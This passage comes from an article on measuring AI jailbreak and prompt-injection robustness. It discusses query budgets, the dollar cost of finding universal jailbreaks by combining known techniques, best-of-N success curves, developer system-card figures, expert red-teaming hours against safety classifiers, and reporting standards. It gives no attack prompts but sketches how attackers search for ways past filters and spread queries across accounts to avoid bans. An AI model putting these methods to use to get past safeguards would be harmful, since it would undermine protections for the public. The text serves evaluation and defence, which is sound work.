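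Account closures can greatly change the result. UK AISI ran its attack on accounts exempt from enforcement and acknowledges that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. If a developer closed each account after 100 flagged prompts, and half of the 660,000 queries were flagged, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. The $330 would then be a small part of the cost. UK AISI also notes that Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people, who may have smaller query budgets and less time.

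*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) expresses an attacker's budget in dollars. Researchers at FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, prompts that work on at least 75% of the requests in one area of serious harm, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They built 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. To save money, they screened each combination on eight requests per area, retested the promising ones on 24, and ran the survivors on all 72.

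| Target | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Cost per jailbreak by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The difference between the first two models and the last two is far too large to be due to chance. The dollar amounts are less certain. The team estimates that an attacker who skipped the screening and tested every combination in full would pay five to eleven times as much per area on Grok and Gemini. Expert combinations were about 12 times as likely to succeed as random ones on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini, so a skilled attacker could pay much less than the cost estimated from random search.

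Timm and colleagues also correct for near-duplicates. Ten successes that all rely on the same trick reveal only one weakness, so the researchers calculate the effective number of different successes from the techniques each pair shares. If ten equally good jailbreaks each had an overlap of 0.5 with every other, they would count as only 1.8 successes, and the estimated number of queries needed to find one would rise by a factor of 5.5. This correction matters for any attack that reuses its own successes.

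The figure of $14,200 for the other two models comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations succeeds, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations work. An attacker would therefore have to try at least 333 on average. The pool contains more than 100 million valid combinations, so even a 0.3% success rate would mean some 300,000 working jailbreaks.

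That minimum also applies only to attackers who draw combinations at random from this pool. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's responses because running them on every combination would have cost too much. UK AISI's searches against filters from the same two developers cost $330 and $210. Those filters protected earlier systems, and both companies have since added defences against the attack, so the amounts aren't directly comparable, but they show how far below such a minimum a better method might go.

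Nasr and colleagues reject any limit based on a realistic attacker. They assume the attacker has a large amount of computing power, as is standard in computer security, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. They accept a defence as secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with good encryption, but not if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours.

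Their position is right for a claim that a defence stops jailbreaks. It is less useful to a developer deciding whether a defence is worth having, since a defence that makes an attack take a hundred times as much effort may deter many people even if it stops no expert. Nasr and colleagues also had to limit their queries, and capped their own evolutionary search at 800.

An evaluation should test well beyond the query budget of the attacker it is concerned with and publish the full curve of attack success rate against number of queries. Readers who care about 100 queries can find that point on a curve that runs to 10,000, but a curve that stops at 100 leaves out the results for larger budgets. If the limit is set in dollars, the evaluation should also give the date, because the same money buys more queries as prices fall.

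### What developers disclose

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safeguards. The clearest recent figures on repeated attempts are for prompt injection, and most come from Anthropic.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | not given |
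| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | not given | not given | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use with safeguards | not given | not given | not given | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | not given | not given | 0% |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the others from VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.6 system card. If every scenario in the first row had been equally vulnerable, a success rate of 4.7% per attempt would have given 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate after 100 attempts was 63%, so some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

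The 0% attack success rate for coding is a strong result, and its contrast with the 78.6% for computer use shows why one figure per model isn't enough. Still, 200 attempts at a single scenario without a successful attack would only put the chance of success per attempt below 1.5%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample of what a browser agent will encounter, up to 2.3% of such situations could still be vulnerable to the same attack. On a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This looks like real progress between the two models, but rates after 15 attempts can't be compared directly with the rates for Opus 4.5 after 10 and 100.

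Other companies gave less detail. VentureBeat compared their 2026 documents and found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks against its connectors, which link the model to other services. Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta reported results on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo without repeated attempts. The comparison covers only prompt injection, so it doesn't show which company discloses the most about jailbreaks.

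### Hours of expert effort

For jailbreaks, government testers and developers more often report how long skilled people took.

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, first system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness |
| UK AISI, system released six months later, biological misuse | over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, using a new method |
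| UK AISI, one model, biological misuse | about 5 hours | Jailbreak |
| UK AISI, same model, other kinds of harm | about 10 minutes | Jailbreak |
| UK AISI, OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in May 2026 | about 6 hours | Hacking tips |
| Anthropic's improved classifiers | over 1,700 hours | No attack got fully detailed answers to all eight questions |

The first two rows come from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The next two come from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, and the fifth comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

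Hours include the thinking time that a query count leaves out, but they depend on who does the work. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts. Each figure also seems to describe a single success, so luck matters. If the first two systems had been equally hard to break, one would still have taken at least 40 times as long as the other by chance about one time in 20. Luck is a less likely explanation here because the second system required a new method.

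The third and fourth rows matter most for test design, because a tester who tried only biological requests would have judged the model about 30 times harder to break than one who tried the other kinds. UK AISI attributes such gaps to extra filters that developers build for particular dangers. UK AISI also found almost no link between a model's general ability and its robustness.

The last row is from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a newer version of Anthropic's filters. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours without a full success, which suggests, by the rule of three, that similar red-teamers would need at least 570 hours on average to find one. According to UK AISI, people found one fully successful attack on the original version in 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,700 hours would produce no success 63% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the new filters are stronger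 than the old ones. The comparison is rough, because the red-teamers may have become more skilled and the two tests may have counted successes differently.

### What to report

A report should give the success rate at every N up to the limit, because the rate at a single N can hide a steep rise and a change of ranking. It should also state the number of requests, the number of separate searches for each request and the rule for stopping. Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking by changing only the number and arrangement of attempts, so "100 queries" doesn't fully describe an evaluation.

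An evaluation that compares attacks should give them the same query limit and count queries the same way. He et al. count every response the target generates, including refusals, blocked responses, warm-up responses and each response in a batch. Alongside that total, the evaluation should also report attacker calls, judge calls, tokens and dollar cost, as well as any suffix or template the tester reused from earlier work.

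The judge needs testing on responses like the ones it will grade. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses, a fifth of them twice. Their automated judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe responses overall, but 7.6% of those about chemical weapons and none of those about hacking. A report that gives only the overall rate would miss this difference. Reviewers who saw neither verdict also re-examined all 84 cases in which the judges and the people had disagreed, and found that the people had been wrong in 18.

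The description of access should include whether the tester saw text, log-probabilities or weights. It should also include the model version, its reasoning effort, any active filters, and whether the developer had exempted the tester's account from bans.

A null result on one request could then read, with invented numbers: "We detected no successes in 10,000 independent Best-of-N attempts with text-only access, the standard filters on and bans suspended. The judge missed 10% of known jailbreaks. With 95% confidence, the chance of success per attempt is below 0.034%, and an attacker using the same method 1,000 times would have less than a 29% chance of succeeding at least once."
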